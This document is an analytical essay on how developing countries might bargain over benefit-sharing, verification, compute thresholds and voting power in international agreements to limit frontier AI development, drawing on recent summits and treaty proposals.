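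AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the nuclear comparison raises false hopes of controlling its spread. Belfield replies that frontier training needs huge, expensive and visible facilities, much as enriching uranium does. Both points seem right. Inspectors could monitor the next large training run, but they could not recover the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

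### The Nagoya Protocol

The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 lets a country that holds useful plants or microbes require companies and researchers to ask permission and agree to share the benefits before using them. The poorer country often owns what the richer one wants, which reverses their usual positions.

This is more like the market for local language data, such as Ugandan radio recordings, than a deal on frontier AI. The protocol's weaknesses would probably carry over too. The United States, with its large biotechnology industry, is not a party, and researchers can often work from a published genetic sequence without asking for a physical sample. An AI company can similarly train on Luganda text that is already online. A country can therefore earn some money from its data, but it is unlikely to gain a say over frontier development in exchange.

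### What a country without a frontier programme can offer

A country that could not build a frontier model anyway gives up little by promising not to, but its promise still has some value. According to Scher and colleagues, if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years. A longer halt would therefore require other countries not to host a frontier project. Belfield compares a state to a tax haven if it offers developers loose rules and plenty of chips.

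CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advises the US government to support useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for frontier computing power of their own. Brazil or India could therefore bargain by offering to limit their frontier computing. Malawi has much less to bargain with, because few companies would build a huge data centre where electricity is scarce. It could still offer a vote at the United Nations, cooperation against criminals, and its part in the legitimacy an agreement gains from near-universal membership.

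Free-riding gives both sides less reason to make the bargain. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that everyone benefits from safer AI, whether or not they helped to pay for it. Malawi would be safer under a US–China halt even if it never joined, and the two powers would gain little from paying Malawi to join. They would have more reason to pay a large group of poor countries that negotiated together.

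A country also has to judge whether the payments will arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that membership costs it $20 million a year in inspections and lost investment, and that richer members promise it $50 million a year. Joining is worthwhile only if the country thinks the chance of payment is above 40%. If the richer members pay half in advance, in a form they can't take back, such as training for its engineers, the country gains $5 million even if the rest never arrives. But it could then take the $25 million and leave. Quarterly exchanges would limit the amount at risk at any one time to about $5 million for the country and $12.5 million for the richer members.

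American promises to share AI have been harder to trust since June 2026, when the US government cut off Fable 5 abroad without warning. Even rich countries feel exposed. Uppsala University (2026) describes Europe's strongest cyber capability as something that a private company grants and a foreign government licenses and can revoke.

The promise to share benefits would also weaken over time if the leading states kept improving their models while others held back. By the time they had to share the benefits, they might no longer need anyone's cooperation. Chips for Peace has this problem because its leading members keep developing frontier AI. A halt that covered everyone would reduce the problem, since a country that left would not be much further behind than when it joined.

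### Who would check

O'Keefe suggests checking compliance through inspections by an international body, reviews in which members assess each other, and the intelligence work that powerful states already do. Scher and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory, giving inspectors continuing access to data centres, and letting the United States and China each check compliance independently. Poor countries could do little of this themselves. They would have to trust the inspectors or rely on the two superpowers, which would each have strong reasons to expose the other's cheating.

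The inspections could take a long time to set up. Belfield notes that the IAEA took 13 years after its founding to agree its model inspection rules. Testing AI models is harder still. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's view that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. A certificate of compliance would show that a developer had followed the rules, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether its model was dangerous.

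O'Keefe's checks concern the safety standards. A country that lets in inspectors could reasonably ask for benefit sharing to be checked just as closely, for example through an annual public list of what each rich member has promised and paid.

### What governments have agreed

Governments have often discussed sharing AI's benefits alongside its risks without making sharing conditional on limits. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first in its series held in a developing country. Its declaration had 86 signatories at publication, including the United States and China, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* counts 91 countries and international organisations. The declaration is voluntary, and critics found it too generic to protect the public.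 The AI scientist Stuart Russell called the commitments "not completely inconsequential", according to Dawn (2026).

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all member states, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* quotes Guterres's argument that "safety travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility. This is perhaps the most useful link between the two aims from any forum, because a health ministry could buy a foreign model with more confidence if it trusted the tests. But Guterres is arguing for common standards, and his argument doesn't require any country to accept limits on frontier AI in return for shared benefits.

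The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November has far fewer supporters. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, and so did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, the signatories cannot offer a credible limit on frontier AI.

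Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) lists safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight as the suggested starting point. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

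China prefers a system centred on the United Nations. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, lists China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, a later action plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has since set up with other countries. The report criticises export controls, on which Chips for Peace depends, as zero-sum thinking.

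| Forum or proposal | On sharing | On risk | Link between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration | Voluntary principles and a platform for exchanging experience | Calls for secure and trustworthy AI, with no concrete duty to regulate | Both appear in one text, with no conditions |
| UN Global Dialogue | Treats building countries' capacity as one of the UN's three pillars for AI | Discussion, with a separate scientific panel | Guterres's case for common tests |
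| Paris Call | Shared alerts about serious incidents | Outside testing "where appropriate", without common limits or deadlines | No exchange among its main promises |
| Barbados summit | Calls for investment in poorer countries and shared chips | A framework within a year and human control of frontier models | Both are requests, with no conditions |
| China's proposals | International cooperation and industrial promotion | Guidelines for trustworthy AI and against loss of control | A principle of balancing development and safety |

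The Barbados proposal could become a small deal in which countries get chips in return for reporting large training runs and letting inspectors check. A regional pool of 1,000 high-end chips would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, before buildings and electricity. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, the pool could reach the amount of computation at which their ban on large training runs applies in about 12 days, so its managers would need to know what users were training. The conditions would be a small burden on the countries, and donors would gain some assurance about a new data centre.

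A bargain over frontier AI itself is much further off. American AI executives signed an agreement with President Trump in September, but *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes it as mainly self-regulation. Poor countries can also get strong Chinese open-weight models without promising anything in return. O'Keefe foresaw in 2024 that Chips for Peace might have to compete with Chinese offers that had fewer conditions.

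### Who sets the limits

Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety cooperation tends to shrink to a few key decision-makers, and that safety rules could hold back efforts to reduce poverty. How much the rules would do so depends heavily on where negotiators set the limits. Scholefield and colleagues review proposals whose thresholds for oversight differ by a factor of 10,000. The table adds the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and compares each threshold with the training run for Sunflower, counting only Sunbird AI's training and not Alibaba's earlier work on the base model.

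| Proposal | Operations above which oversight begins | Largest run without oversight, compared with Sunflower's |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | 4 times as large |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 43 times |
| Bilge | 10^23 | 430 times |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | 4,300 times |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | 43,000 times |

A Ugandan team that wanted to train on five times as much text would have to involve an international regulator under the lowest threshold, but no language project of this kind comes close to a threshold in the middle of the range. Negotiators from Washington or Beijing may hardly notice the difference, which is a good reason to include someone from Kampala in the negotiations.

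Developing countries have less capacity to absorb a pandemic or a cyberattack, so they could well want stricter limits on frontier models than the countries that profit from those models.

Scher and colleagues would give control to an Executive Council that starts with the United States and China and might later admit other powerful states. They argue that a small group can act faster. Scholefield and colleagues would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause dangerous development. Belfield's 2024 list of the network's members included no developing countries, though Kenya has since joined. Guterres thinks countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

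Giving each country one vote would satisfy that demand, but the United States and China would almost certainly refuse to let a majority set limits on their companies. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a possible model for a compromise. Its fund helps developing countries comply, and those countries hold half the seats on the committee that runs it. An AI agreement could leave the frontier limits largely to the states that have frontier developers, while giving developing countries an equal vote on the money and on exemptions for small models.

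O'Keefe wants likely recipients involved from the beginning. That would mean they help draft the framework that Guterres wants by late 2027, before the thresholds are settled.
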